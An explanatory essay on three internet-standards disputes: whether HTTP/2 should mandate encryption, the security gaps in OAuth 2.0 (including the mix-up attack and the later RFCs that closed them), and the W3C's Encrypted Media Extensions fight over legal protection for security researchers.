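HTTP/2 loads pages faster than its predecessor by sending many requests at once over one connection. It was based on SPDY, a Google protocol that browsers used only over TLS. The HTTP working group adopted SPDY's design in 2012 but left open whether encryption should remain compulsory. The IETF's rule on strong security did not settle the question, because it lets users switch security mechanisms off.

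In November 2013, days after the IETF had discussed the Snowden disclosures in Vancouver, the group's chair, Mark Nottingham, put three options to the mailing list:

- Encrypt connections to ordinary "http" addresses where possible, without checking the server's identity.
- Encrypt them and check the identity as well.
- Use HTTP/2 on the open internet only for "https" addresses, and leave the rest to the older version.

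Nottingham thought the third option had the most support, especially from browser makers. They were concerned about surveillance, and they also wanted to avoid broken connections. Many devices on the internet inspect or alter unencrypted web traffic, and some break connections that use an unfamiliar protocol. Encryption hides the new protocol from these devices. Faster pages would also give website owners a reason to switch to HTTPS.

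Opponents of mandatory encryption in HTTP/2 argued that some people could not easily comply. In 2013 most website owners had to buy certificates and renew them by hand. A home printer or router has no public name for a certificate authority to check. A school with a slow connection could keep one copy of a popular page for all its pupils, but not if each pupil's connection was encrypted. Other opponents thought a transport protocol should not decide a site's privacy policy. Encryption without an identity check seemed a possible compromise because it would protect against passive eavesdropping, but critics feared sites would adopt it instead of HTTPS.

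The HTTP working group could not reach rough consensus on requiring encryption. RFC 7540, published in May 2015, defines HTTP/2 both over TLS and unencrypted. It leaves encryption optional but restricts its quality. A server that uses TLS 1.2 with HTTP/2 SHOULD NOT choose any method on a long list of older ones, including static RSA, and a browser may end the connection if it does.

Browser makers then settled the question for the public web by supporting HTTP/2 only over TLS in Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Microsoft's browsers. A website owner who wanted the faster protocol had to obtain a certificate, although the specification did not require one. Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote the web caching software Varnish, complained in *ACM Queue* in January 2015 that browser makers were forcing a political agenda on everyone. He also noted that the same browsers treated self-signed certificates as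 dangerous, although these offered secrecy at little cost.

Kamp was right that a few companies had made a decision on which the working group could not agree. They had a reason to require encryption, and they could do so because each controlled its own browser and almost every visitor to a public website used one of these browsers. By contrast, a MUST in the IPv6 requirements did not persuade all vendors to include IPsec. The browser companies' decision did not bind other software, such as mobile apps and programs that exchange data between servers.

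Leaving the unencrypted mode in the specification was useful to companies that run HTTP/2 without TLS between their own servers, for example with Google's gRPC software, where another layer may provide the encryption. It also caused some harm. In 2020 the security firm Bishop Fox showed that some proxies, which stand in front of a website's servers and control access to them, would forward an attacker's request to switch to unencrypted HTTP/2. The attacker could then reach pages that the proxy was supposed to block. The proxies should not have forwarded the request, so the fault was partly theirs. The IETF's 2022 revision of HTTP/2 deprecated that way of switching, which few people had used, but kept the unencrypted mode.

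### Encryption on the web in 2025

Google reported in October 2025 that HTTPS carried between 95 and 99% of page loads in Chrome, compared with 30 to 45% in 2015. Most of the growth came before 2020. Google also announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

Browser makers' decision on HTTP/2 probably contributed to this growth, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the same years. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in search results in 2014. Let's Encrypt began offering free, automatically renewed certificates to the public in December 2015, which removed much of the cost that opponents had complained about. In 2018, Chrome began to label all unencrypted pages "Not secure".

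TLS 1.3 also spread quickly, although the operators had warned that losing visibility might slow it down. In mid-2025 about 75% of the popular websites in Qualys's SSL Pulse survey supported it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it received used a key exchange that is designed to resist quantum computers and requires TLS 1.3. These figures cover public websites. Any delay that the operators predicted would have occurred inside company data centres, where outside surveys cannot measure connections.

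HTTP/3, which the IETF published in 2022, does not offer the option of unencrypted connections that divided the HTTP working group. It runs over QUIC, a transport protocol that has TLS 1.3 built in and no unencrypted mode. By 2025 HTTP/3 carried about a fifth of the web requests that Cloudflare handled, and HTTP/2 about half.

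## OAuth 2.0: an authorization framework with parts left undefined

OAuth 2.0 lets people give an application limited access to an account they hold elsewhere without sharing their password. Many "log in with Google" or "log in with Facebook" buttons are built on it. The IETF published the specification in October 2012. It relies on TLS for much of its security and explicitly leaves several necessary parts for others to define.

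### Access without a password

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would have to give the printing service her password. The service could then do anything in her account, she could shut it out only by changing the password, and anyone who broke into the service could take over the account.

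With OAuth, the printing service instead receives an access token, a string that represents permission to do certain things for a certain time. The photo site runs an authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the photos. The printing service is called the client. Its developer registers it with the photo site in advance, and usually receives a public identifier and a secret. The most common procedure, the authorization code flow, then works like this:

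1. The user asks the printing service to fetch her photos. It redirects her browser to the authorization server, along with its identifier, a return address and a random value called "state".
2. She logs in at the authorization server and approves the request.
3. The authorization server redirects her browser to the return address with a single-use code and the same state value.
4. The printing service checks that the state value is the one it sent, so that an attacker cannot slip a code into her session.
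5. It sends the code, its identifier and its secret directly to the authorization server, which checks them and returns an access token.
6. It presents the token to the resource server, which supplies the photos.

The code passes through the browser, where other software might see it, but the token does not. Anyone who steals the code also needs the client's secret to exchange it for a token. Hardt defines three other flows, including an "implicit" one that sends the token itself through the browser and one in which the user gives the client a password.

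### What version 2.0 dropped and what it left open

A small group of web developers wrote OAuth 1.0 outside any standards body, and the IETF published it as an informational document in 2010. Under 1.0, a client normally signed each request with its own secret and a second secret belonging to the token, so someone who intercepted a request could not use the token to make a different one. Clients could instead skip signing and send the secrets themselves over an encrypted connection.

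OAuth 2.0 removed signatures from the core protocol. Most clients use bearer tokens, which the IETF defined in a companion standard, RFC 6750. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without proving that it belongs to them. TLS protects the token in transit, but it doesn't prevent misuse if the client logs the token or sends it to a dishonest server, which can then use it elsewhere.

Hardt also placed several things outside the specification:

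- how a client registers with an authorization server
- how a client finds the addresses of the authorization server
- what a token contains, and how the resource server checks it with the authorization server

Version 1.0 had also left registration and server addresses to each service, so signing was the only one of these protections that version 2.0 removed. But the undefined token format mattered more in 2.0 because it separated the server that issues tokens from the server that accepts them. If different companies make the two servers, they have to agree on a format.

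Hardt acknowledged these gaps in the specification, warning that the framework, on its own, "is likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". A client has to be configured by hand for each authorization server until later documents fill in the missing parts.

### The argument over signed tokens

Eran Hammer, then the editor of OAuth 2.0 and publishing as Hammer-Lahav, tried to bring signatures back as an option. In *OAuth 2.0 MAC Token and Authentication*, Hammer-Lahav (2011) proposed a token that came with a secret key, which the client would use to compute a code for each request, much as in version 1.0.

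At an IETF meeting in November 2011, Stephen Farrell, a Security Area Director, asked whether the specification should make some type of token mandatory to implement. Barry Leiba (2011), a chair of the working group, reported the question to its mailing list and suggested a compromise under which general-purpose toolkits would have to support both bearer and signed tokens, while developers writing for one known service could choose.

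Jones (2011), who worked at Microsoft, strongly objected to requiring signed tokens, arguing that they were unnecessary and that the market had shown implementers did not want them. John Bradley could accept a mandatory token type only if it was the bearer token. Hammer expected most providers to ignore a requirement to support signed tokens and most developers to choose bearer tokens anyway. The published standard requires neither type, and Hammer's signed tokens never became a standard.

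Hammer had argued in public that bearer tokens were unsafe, partly because developers switch off TLS certificate checks when these cause errors. Yaron Goland's *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens* replied that OAuth 2.0 already addressed the attacks Hammer listed, although Goland considered it an interesting question whether tokens needed a second layer of protection. Goland's reply works for a client that follows the TLS rules, but a second layer is useful mainly when someone has broken one of them.

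### Hammer's resignation

The interoperability warning came out of Farrell's review of the draft. Farrell said that a phrase about access "previously arranged" with the server might lead the IESG to doubt that the specification suited broad use. Hammer responded by adding the warning, saying that there was "no way to sugar coat reality" and that bluntness might prevent a long debate later (quoted in Farrell 2012).

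Richer (2012), from the research organisation MITRE, called the wording "a bit overdramatic" and wanted to replace it with references to companion documents on token formats, registration and discovery. He thought the group had succeeded in limiting the core specification to getting a token, and that developers could combine that specification with other parts as needed. The same client library could fetch a random string from one server and a signed token from another. Hunt (2012), from Oracle, added that a client has to be written for a particular service's interface anyway, so even a perfectly uniform OAuth would not make it work with other services.

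Hammer rejected the references because the companion documents, as they stood, would not make products work together. He added only the words "on its own". He had seen companies exchange one kind of login record for another, with no user involved, and call it OAuth, and he regretted that the specification allowed this.

Hammer resigned in June 2012, withdrew his name from the specification and explained his reasons the next month in a post called *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, which Strubbl (2017) saved. After three years and more than two dozen drafts, he thought the specification had failed at its two main goals, security and interoperability. He blamed a conflict between companies selling business software, which wanted a framework that fitted their existing systems, and web developers, who wanted a slightly improved OAuth 1.0 and had since left. Hammer conceded that an expert in web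 security could build a safe product from OAuth 2.0, but expected most developers to build unsafe ones. He predicted that it would be widely adopted for lack of alternatives, and that there would be major security failures within a couple of years.

Supporters of the framework disputed Hammer's account of the group more than his list of gaps. Tschofenig (2012), who also chaired the group, wrote that Hammer left because the group disagreed with him, particularly on a security design decision, and that this happened in other groups too. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, by an analyst who chaired a project building on OAuth, argued that Hammer had no product at stake and so could hold out for purer, less commercially realistic designs. In support of OAuth 2.0, the analyst pointed to new protocols already built on it, such as OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to log users in.

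A participant in the IETF's July 2012 discussion of the post compared OAuth with TLS, which most developers use through a library without reading the specification. That would answer Hammer's worry about inexpert developers, but a library has to account for the options each provider has chosen. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), by a manager who had worked on the OAuth server at the Russian company Yandex, supports Hammer on this and criticises how many details the specification left to implementers, beginning with the addresses of the servers.

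### The mix-up attack

In a mix-up attack, a client confuses two authorization servers and sends one server's code to the other. Suppose the printing service can fetch photos from several sites, and an attacker runs one of them:

1. The user chooses the attacker's site. The printing service makes a note of this and redirects her browser there.
2. The attacker's server redirects her browser to the honest photo site, using the printing service's public identifier at that site and the state value it has just received.
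3. She logs in at the honest site, which sends her browser back to the printing service with a code.
4. The state value matches. The printing service believes that the code came from the attacker's site and sends it there to exchange it for a token.

If the honest site has not given the printing service a secret, the attacker can exchange the code for a token and read the user's photos directly. If there is a secret, the attacker starts a new session at the printing service, chooses the honest site and submits the user's code. The printing service exchanges it and treats the attacker as the user.

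An alert user might notice in step 2 that she is not on the site she chose. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) describes another version of the attack that avoids this. The user chooses the honest site, but an attacker on her Wi-Fi network alters that first request, which is often unencrypted, so that the printing service records the attacker's site instead. The attacker then alters the reply to send her to the honest site, as she expects.

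The attack works even when the client and the honest server both follow the specification. The server's response contains a code and a state value but nothing that identifies the server, so the client cannot check who sent it. The attack requires a client that deals with a dishonest authorization server and uses the same return address for all servers.

### What the formal analysis proved

Hammer had complained that the group could not analyse OAuth 2.0 properly because there was no actual protocol. Fett and colleagues got around this by combining the specification with the IETF's security recommendations and the usual good practice for websites, then describing the result mathematically, along with the browsers and servers that run it. Their model includes browser windows, scripts, cookies and redirects. All four flows can run at once, and the attacker can control the network and some of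 the clients, authorization servers and browsers.

"A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0" defines three security properties. Authorization means that an attacker cannot reach a user's data, and authentication means that an attacker cannot log in as the user. Session integrity means that an attacker cannot make a user's browser log in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. The attempt to prove these properties revealed four attacks.

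| Attack | How it works | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 307 redirect | The authorization server sends the user back with HTTP status code 307, which makes the browser resend the login form, including the password, to a malicious client | Use status code 303, which drops the form |
| Mix-up | The client sends an honest server's code to the attacker's server | Name the authorization server in its response |
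| State leak | The page the user returns to links to the attacker's site, and the browser passes on that page's full address, which contains the state value | Accept each state value once, and tell browsers not to pass on the address |
| Naïve session integrity | The client works out which server the user chose from the return address, and the attacker's server uses the honest server's return address with a code for the attacker's own account | Record the user's choice at the start |

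The 307 attack gives a malicious client the user's password, which OAuth was meant to keep from clients. In the specification, Hardt explicitly allowed any method of redirection and described the choice as "an implementation detail".

The fourth fix also shows why a client needs two protections. It has to record the user's choice to stop the naïve session attack, but it also has to check who sent the response, because a client that only records the choice is open to the mix-up attack.

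Fett and colleagues tested the attacks on real software. The mix-up attack worked on two open-source programs for OpenID Connect, the state leak on Facebook's PHP toolkit, and the fourth attack on nytimes.com. They then proved that OAuth 2.0 with the fixes had all three properties in their model. The proof shows that the design could be made sound without replacing it, but it does not cover programs that ignore the recommendations, or OpenID Connect, which adds its own details.

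The researchers found these flaws by analysis, so their work is weak evidence for Hammer's prediction of major security failures. An earlier attack on Facebook's login seems to fit the prediction better, though OAuth was only part of the cause. According to Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook*, Egor Homakov showed how to steal login credentials for any application that a user had already authorised on Facebook, but his attack also needed a bug in the Chrome browser.

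### How later documents filled the gaps

The working group published its threat model, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819; Lodderstedt, 2013), three months after the standard. Fett and colleagues later built its advice to developers into their own model, and the mix-up attack still succeeded, so following the advice was not enough to prevent it.

RFC 7591 standardised dynamic client registration in 2015. A client sends the authorization server a description of itself, such as its name and return addresses, and receives an identifier and sometimes a secret, so no developer has to fill in a form. This suits clients that connect to servers their developers did not know about, as in the Model Context Protocol, which uses OAuth for access to remote tools. However, the server cannot tell from the description alone whether a client is what it claims to be. Fett and colleagues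 also pointed out that a client that registers automatically with any server may register with a malicious one. This is a condition for the mix-up attack, so filling the gap in registration made another gap in OAuth more dangerous.

The IETF took much longer to close that second gap. The working group drafted a remedy for the mix-up attack in 2016, but RFC 9207 did not appear until 2022. Under RFC 9207, the authorization server adds its own identifier to the response in a field called "iss", for issuer. The client compares this with the identifier of the server it recorded at the start and stops if they differ.

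RFC 9449, published in 2023, brought back signed requests in a different form, called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The client creates a pair of keys and uses the private one to sign a short statement for each request, containing the request's address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the resource server rejects the token if it arrives without a matching signature, so a thief would need the private key as well. Jones and Bradley, who in 2011 had both opposed making signed tokens mandatory, helped write the RFC. DPoP is optional, so they had not necessarily changed their minds. An earlier standard, RFC 8705 of 2020, ties tokens to clients' TLS certificates, but many browser and mobile applications have no practical way to use it.

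| What OAuth 2.0 left out | Repair | Time after OAuth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed threat model | RFC 6819, January 2013 | 3 months |
| Client registration | RFC 7591, July 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| Discovery of server addresses | RFC 8414, June 2018 | 5 years 8 months |
| Common token format | RFC 9068, October 2021 | 9 years |
| Server's identity in the response | RFC 9207, March 2022 | 9 years 5 months |
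| Signed requests | RFC 9449, September 2023 | 10 years 11 months |
| Updated security rules | RFC 9700, January 2025 | 12 years 3 months |

These are publication dates, and products took longer to follow. The first six documents describe features or give advice that a developer can ignore while still conforming to the 2012 standard.

RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley, Fett and colleagues, 2025), is firmer. It forbids the flow in which the user gives the client a password and advises against the implicit flow. Authorization servers must compare return addresses exactly and must not use a 307 redirect when it could pass on a password. Clients that deal with more than one authorization server must defend against mix-up attacks. But the RFC only recommends tying tokens to their holders, so bearer tokens remain acceptable.

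The advice needs regular updating. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), drafted by December 2025, adds guidance on newly discovered threats. It would also amend three standards for extensions that let clients use signed statements in place of a secret or a user's approval. Fett and colleagues' proof covers the four flows in the core standard, and each extension can introduce attacks that the proof does not address.

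The working group has also been preparing OAuth 2.1 since 2020, and it was still a draft at the end of 2025. It merges the core specification with the later security rules, removes the implicit and password flows, and requires PKCE in the authorization code flow. With PKCE, the client commits to a random secret in its first request and reveals it when exchanging the code, so a stolen code is useless by itself. In his resignation post, Hammer had wished for a ten-page document covering what most websites needed, "A 2.1 that's really 1.5". The OAuth 2.1 draft is far longer and still allows bearer tokens.

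### Whether flexibility explains the adoption

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and many other companies had adopted OAuth 2.0 by 2016. Fett and colleagues wrote that it let billions of users log in at millions of sites or share data with them. Richer and the Forrester analyst credited its flexibility. They were right that other groups could build on it, and that flexibility also let the IETF add most of the missing protections in separate documents without breaking existing products. OAuth 2.0 therefore meets Thaler and Aboba's condition for recovering from early security flaws, although several of the corrections took around a decade.

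OAuth 2.0 may also have spread for reasons other than its flexibility. Developers found version 1.0's signatures hard to implement correctly, and bearer tokens removed the need for them. Large providers also had enough influence that developers would follow whatever they chose. Hammer noted in 2012 that Facebook was still running a draft from a year and a half earlier and had no reason to update, since a client written for Facebook was unlikely to work with another provider anyway. The finished framework's options and the companion documents therefore had little to do with Facebook's adoption. Manual registration also took little effort for a client that used only a few well-known providers.

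Some of these omissions would have been harder to avoid than others. Mandatory signatures might well have slowed adoption, or led providers to ignore the rule, as Hammer himself expected. Naming the authorization server in its response would have added one short field and a comparison, and requiring a 303 redirect would have taken almost no effort. Neither change would have stopped anyone from building on the framework, so the wish for flexibility does not explain why the 2012 standard lacked them.

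## Encrypted Media Extensions: the W3C and protection for security researchers

The IETF filled most of OAuth's gaps by publishing further technical documents. In the dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a W3C standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers, critics instead asked the companies behind the standard for a legal promise not to sue people who study the software for flaws. The W3C published the standard in September 2017 without that promise.

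### What EME standardises

Film studios generally require streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop viewers from copying what they watch. For years, viewers had to install a browser plug-in for this, such as Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight. According to Halpin's *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (2017), Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) as a replacement in 2012 and was using it the next year.

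With EME, a web page plays a protected film with the help of a decryption module, a program that the browser or operating system supplies:

1. The browser finds that the video is encrypted and alerts the page.
2. The page asks for a DRM system that the streaming service supports, and the browser starts the matching module.
3. The module produces a licence request, which the page sends to the service's licence server.
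4. The server checks, for example, that the viewer has a subscription, and returns a licence containing the keys.
5. The page hands the licence to the module, which decrypts the film.

EME defines how the page and the browser exchange these messages, but it does not define the module. Every browser that supports EME must include Clear Key, a simple system that gives studios little protection because it handles its keys unencrypted. Commercial services rely on closed modules instead. Chrome and Firefox use Google's Widevine, Microsoft has PlayReady, and Apple has FairPlay. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a working draft of the next version, also defines the exchange but not the module.

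The specification does set rules for modules. For instance, a module must not open its own network connections, and browser makers must obtain enough information from its maker to judge its security. The 2026 draft warns that an attacker who exploits a poorly contained module may gain control of the whole computer. Browsers can reduce this danger by running the module in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. But Tim Berners-Lee, then the W3C's Director, acknowledged in *On EME in HTML5* (2017) that EME did not define how far the sandbox had to protect the user, although Firefox and Chrome both used one. When a commenter raised the idea of specifying it, the working group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that an earlier request for such work had been outside the group's charter.

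### Why researchers wanted legal protection

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company can sue even if the person had a lawful purpose. Canada and the European Union have similar laws. A researcher who suspects that a decryption module spies on viewers may have to break its protection to find out. Lawyers for copyright holders have also argued that publishing a flaw can itself help others circumvent the protection.

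The DMCA has exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Halpin considered them hard to rely on, because researchers can lose protection if they share findings with anyone but the manufacturer in a way that might help copyright infringers. He cited Hewlett-Packard's legal threat against the research group SnoSoft in 2002. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) collected testimony from researchers who had held back. One of them, Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, told the US Copyright Office that he had followed a lawyer's advice not to examine several insulin pumps. This is good evidence that the law deterred research, but none of it concerned browsers.

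The EFF had joined the W3C in 2013 to oppose EME. In January 2016 it offered to drop its opposition if the W3C adopted a "nonaggression covenant". Under the text that the EFF published, everyone taking part in a working group on a DRM-related specification would promise not to use anti-circumvention law to sue anyone for:

- circumventing a product built to the specification
- publishing a product that does not conform to it
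- disclosing a flaw in the specification or in any product built to it

Under the covenant, companies could still sue for ordinary copyright infringement. The EFF asked the W3C to put the covenant in the charters of the relevant working groups, or in other policy documents where it would be more effective. The EFF modeled it on the W3C's patent policy, under which companies that help write a standard let everyone use their relevant patents without payment. Like the covenant, that policy does not bind companies outside the W3C, but the EFF argued that it had given developers enough legal certainty to build on web standards. The EFF also thought that DRM makers, many of which were W3C members, could bring the lawsuits the covenant was meant to prevent more easily than film studios could.

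The covenant had supporters among prominent security researchers, including Bruce Schneier, Matt Blaze and Matthew Green. But it would have protected competitors as well as researchers: someone could have built an unlicensed video player that ignored a studio's restrictions, and no participant could have sued over the circumvention alone. Doctorow (2016), the EFF's representative at the W3C, reported an emerging consensus about the risk to security researchers but wrote that members had not yet discussed competing products in detail. He argued that companies would give up little, because the covenant would not have prevented any of 46 major court decisions the EFF had reviewed. That reassured companies about their existing rights, but it also meant the covenant's value lay in preventing legal threats, which are less well documented than court cases.

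### The charter dispute of 2016

The charter of the HTML Media Extensions Working Group, which was writing EME, expired on 31 March 2016. The EFF formally objected to extending it without the covenant. The W3C set up a task force, whose members exchanged hundreds of emails over several months. The W3C also took the subject to an Advisory Committee meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where protesters from the Free Software Foundation gathered outside. *Fighting DRM in HTML, again* (Willis, 2016) reported that the Foundation opposed any DRM in web standards, while the Open Source Initiative supported the covenant as a condition for open-source products.

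The W3C announced in *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* that it had extended the working group's charter to the end of September without a covenant, because members had not reached consensus on one. According to Doctorow, Berners-Lee had considered three choices: requiring members to sign a covenant before the group could continue, requiring one before EME could become a standard, or letting the work go on without one. Doctorow then asked the working group to adopt the second. Cotton refused to consider the proposal because it was outside the group's charter.

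The W3C defended Cotton's ruling, noting that the Advisory Committee had already discussed the covenant at length. The working group could not discuss it without a change to its charter, and the wider membership, which reviewed the charter, could not agree to change it. Under rough consensus at the IETF, the group would at least have had to answer the objection. The W3C generally lets an existing group carry on when members disagree about its charter, so the lack of consensus favoured those who wanted to continue.

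The W3C and the EFF also disagree about whether members ever voted on the covenant. The W3C wrote that a large majority of members did not want to accept it, and mentioned a version "they voted on" that differed from the public one. The EFF said the W3C had never put the question to its members. Advisory Committee discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many members took part or what the companies that opposed the covenant said.

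### The Director's reasons

By the time the W3C decided, every major browser already supported EME. Berners-Lee argued in the W3C's February 2017 post that the consortium could not forbid DRM, and that if it refused EME, browser makers would develop it elsewhere or studios would move viewers to their own apps. He also compared how much a company can learn about a viewer in each case. Someone who plays a DVD reveals nothing. An app on a phone or computer can report exactly which scenes a person watches, and might get access to their calendar or other data. With EME, the service learns that the viewer has unlocked the film, but the browser can stop the decryption module from sending anything more.

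The comparison with plug-ins was the strongest part of the case. Plug-ins such as Flash had wide access to the computer, and criminals had exploited their flaws for years. W3C (2017) argued that EME put the browser in control instead and shielded users from plug-in vulnerabilities. This improved security, but it was not a reason to reject the covenant, because the W3C could have adopted both if its members had agreed.

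Berners-Lee thought the covenant failed because EME offered too little leverage and because the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue. The EFF had disputed the second point in its argument about DRM makers. It later responded to the first by pointing out that the W3C lent the project its staff, patent protection and moral authority, all of which the companies valued. Halpin's simpler explanation was that the patent policy protects each company from the others' patents, whereas companies would have given up a legal right under the covenant for no clear benefit.

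### The ruling of July 2017

In March 2017 the W3C asked its members to review EME as a finished standard. Le Hégaret (2017), a senior staff member, had just referred to "23 or so objections" to the working group's latest charter extension. New objections followed, including one from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Pitts (2017) published this objection in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* and explained that many of the foundation's developers do security research.

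On 6 July the W3C announced Berners-Lee's decision to publish. The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* groups the objections under seven headings.

| Objection | Berners-Lee's answer |
|---|---|
| Users lack adequate protection | The rules for modules were already there but scattered, so the editors should gather them in one place |
| Free software projects cannot easily support EME | They can implement EME itself and Clear Key, and nobody has to implement it |
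| EME does not define the module | Overruled for the first version, but open for later ones |
| There is no covenant | Overruled, because members had not reached consensus |
| People with disabilities cannot adapt the video | EME is better than the alternatives, and captions remain available |
| New browsers face obstacles | Some new browsers had already added EME and a popular module |
| Libraries cannot archive protected films | He agreed with the concern but ruled it out of scope, as a problem of DRM and copyright law |

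Berners-Lee reasoned that members had strongly supported starting the work with no mention of a covenant, so a minority should not block it over one at the end. He recommended that companies not use the DMCA against security and privacy researchers and invited them to adopt voluntary guidelines for handling reports of flaws, but neither was binding. He also conceded that because the modules were closed, the specification could not technically enforce complete protection for users.

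Outside groups had been asking for the same protection. Tom's Hardware's *W3C Responds To WHATWG's Demand For Legal Protection For EME Security Researchers* reports that the W3C said it had no power over jurisdictions that prosecute researchers. This was true, but the critics had asked only that the companies promise not to sue.

### The appeal and the EFF's resignation

W3C rules let members force a vote on a Director's decision if at least 5% of them asked for one, which had never happened. The EFF submitted an appeal on 12 July. Doctorow withdrew it for a week because he had a workshop to teach, according to his note in Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017). After he filed it again, more than 5% of members supported a vote.

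In the appeal, the EFF argued that the benefits Berners-Lee had listed depended on the covenant. A sandbox protects privacy only if outsiders can check it and report defects. EME leaves room for captions and warnings, but nobody can write them by hand for every film. A program could scan a streaming service's whole catalogue for flashing images that may trigger epileptic seizures, but it would have to get past the encryption. A new company seeking a licence for a module would have to promise not to do lawful things that established companies disliked.

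The EFF asked for a vote on whether members should negotiate a covenant before the W3C published EME. Mercier (2017), of the W3C staff, instead announced a vote in which members could approve or reject the decision to publish, or abstain, and said that a rejection would lead to further discussion. A member who wanted both EME and the covenant therefore could not express that in the vote.

The vote ended in mid-September with 108 members in favour, 57 against and 20 abstaining. InfoQ (2017) puts support at 58.4%, counting abstentions. Halpin gives the W3C's membership that July as 475, so about 39% of members voted. A clear majority supported publication, but the vote was far from the consensus the W3C aims for.

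The W3C published EME on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day. Doctorow wrote in the resignation letter that the W3C had given browsers used by billions of people a "legally unauditable attack-surface". Jeff Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility even though they did not get the covenant. The reorganised rules for modules support this claim to a limited extent, since they made existing requirements easier to find.

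### Halpin's objection: off by default

Harry Halpin, a W3C staff member who later resigned over EME, filed a formal objection as an individual in August 2016. His request was more modest than the covenant. He wanted browsers to keep EME off until the user agreed to turn it on, as they already did with location sharing. He wrote that Firefox had installed a module on many computers through a silent update, whereas people had at least been able to refuse a plug-in.

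Watson (2016), who worked at Netflix and was one of EME's editors, replied that Firefox's sandbox was open source, so anyone could check what the module could reach. He argued that containing a module so well that it added no risk was better than asking users to accept a risk. He agreed that browsers should ask if a module did add risk. The standard followed Watson's approach. A browser SHOULD inform users or obtain their consent before it loads a module that it cannot sufficiently sandbox, but the browser's maker judges whether the sandboxing is sufficient.

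The July 2017 ruling did not mention default settings, and Halpin (2017) complained that the W3C had ignored his objection although it was technical and within scope. His complaint was fair, because the working group could have made the change he wanted without any company giving up a legal right. His supporting argument that a faulty module would share memory with the pages of other websites was weaker, because Chrome and Firefox ran the module in a separate process. A prompt might also have done little for security, since most people who want to watch a film will click "allow".

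### Who took part in the working group

Halpin also counted 273 members in the working group, with 70 invited experts, whom he left out of the percentages. Browser and DRM companies made up 53%. Civil society groups, accessibility experts and trade associations that supported DRM each made up 4%. About two-thirds came from the United States and Europe and a third from Asia, with nobody from India or Africa. The mailing list carried 3,427 messages, and traffic rose sharply when civil society groups tried to stop EME from advancing.

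Halpin called the figures preliminary, and he had been a party to the dispute. The figures fit the group's choice of work, because the companies that dominated it needed an interface and had no interest in opening their modules. They explain the loss of the covenant less well, since that happened among the W3C's whole membership, where Google and the EFF each had one vote. Cost may have limited who could join. A large company paid $77,000 a year and a non-profit $7,900, and smaller groups also had to find staff time for years of discussion.

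### What happened to researchers and viewers

Researchers have repeatedly broken decryption modules and published the results. In June 2016, a team from Israel and Germany announced a flaw in Chrome's use of Widevine that let viewers save decrypted films. The EFF cited it as proof that modules needed more scrutiny. In 2019, the British researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken the software-only version of Widevine. In 2024, the Polish company Security Explorations showed how to extract PlayReady's keys on Windows. These flaws mainly threatened studios, because they made films easier to copy, and they do not show that EME endangered viewers.

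A flaw outside the browser shows that the danger to users was real. In 2016 Gal Beniamini exploited a bug in the Widevine component on phones with Qualcomm chips to break into the part of the chip that guards its most sensitive secrets. He then extracted keys that protect a phone's stored data. The attack did not come through a web page, so EME did not cause it, but it fits the specification's warning about modules with access to hardware.

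The best evidence of harm to viewers concerns privacy. In *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (2023), Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque tested how browsers handled Widevine and found that many gave websites a device identifier without asking the user. A site could use it to recognise someone who had cleared their cookies. EME requires browsers to protect such identifiers and to inform users or ask for consent, so browser makers bear much of the blame. The W3C bears some too, because its test suite did not check whether browsers followed the privacy rules, as Halpin had noted in 2017.

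As of 2017, Halpin knew of no DMCA case over browser-based DRM, and no lawsuit against a researcher for reporting a flaw in an EME module has become widely known since. The closest case was in November 2020, when Google had the code-hosting site GitHub remove copies of a browser extension that extracted Widevine's keys. Its author presented it as a demonstration, but anyone could have used it to copy films. The covenant might not have helped, because it barred lawsuits but did not mention takedown notices.

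There is therefore little evidence that the missing covenant did harm. But a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice usually leaves no public record, so the small number of known threats does not show that few people were deterred. Some researchers were not deterred, since the privacy study reverse-engineered Widevine and published the results, though that work was done in France.

US law has also moved partway towards what the EFF wanted. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. An exemption for good-faith security research, approved in 2015, took effect for most consumer devices in October 2016. The Librarian removed its limits on types of device in 2018, dropped a condition in 2021 that the research break no other law, and renewed it in 2024. The exemption covers breaking a protection but not distributing tools that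 do so, and it does not apply abroad. The EFF challenged section 1201 in court on behalf of Matthew Green and another researcher, but a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2024.

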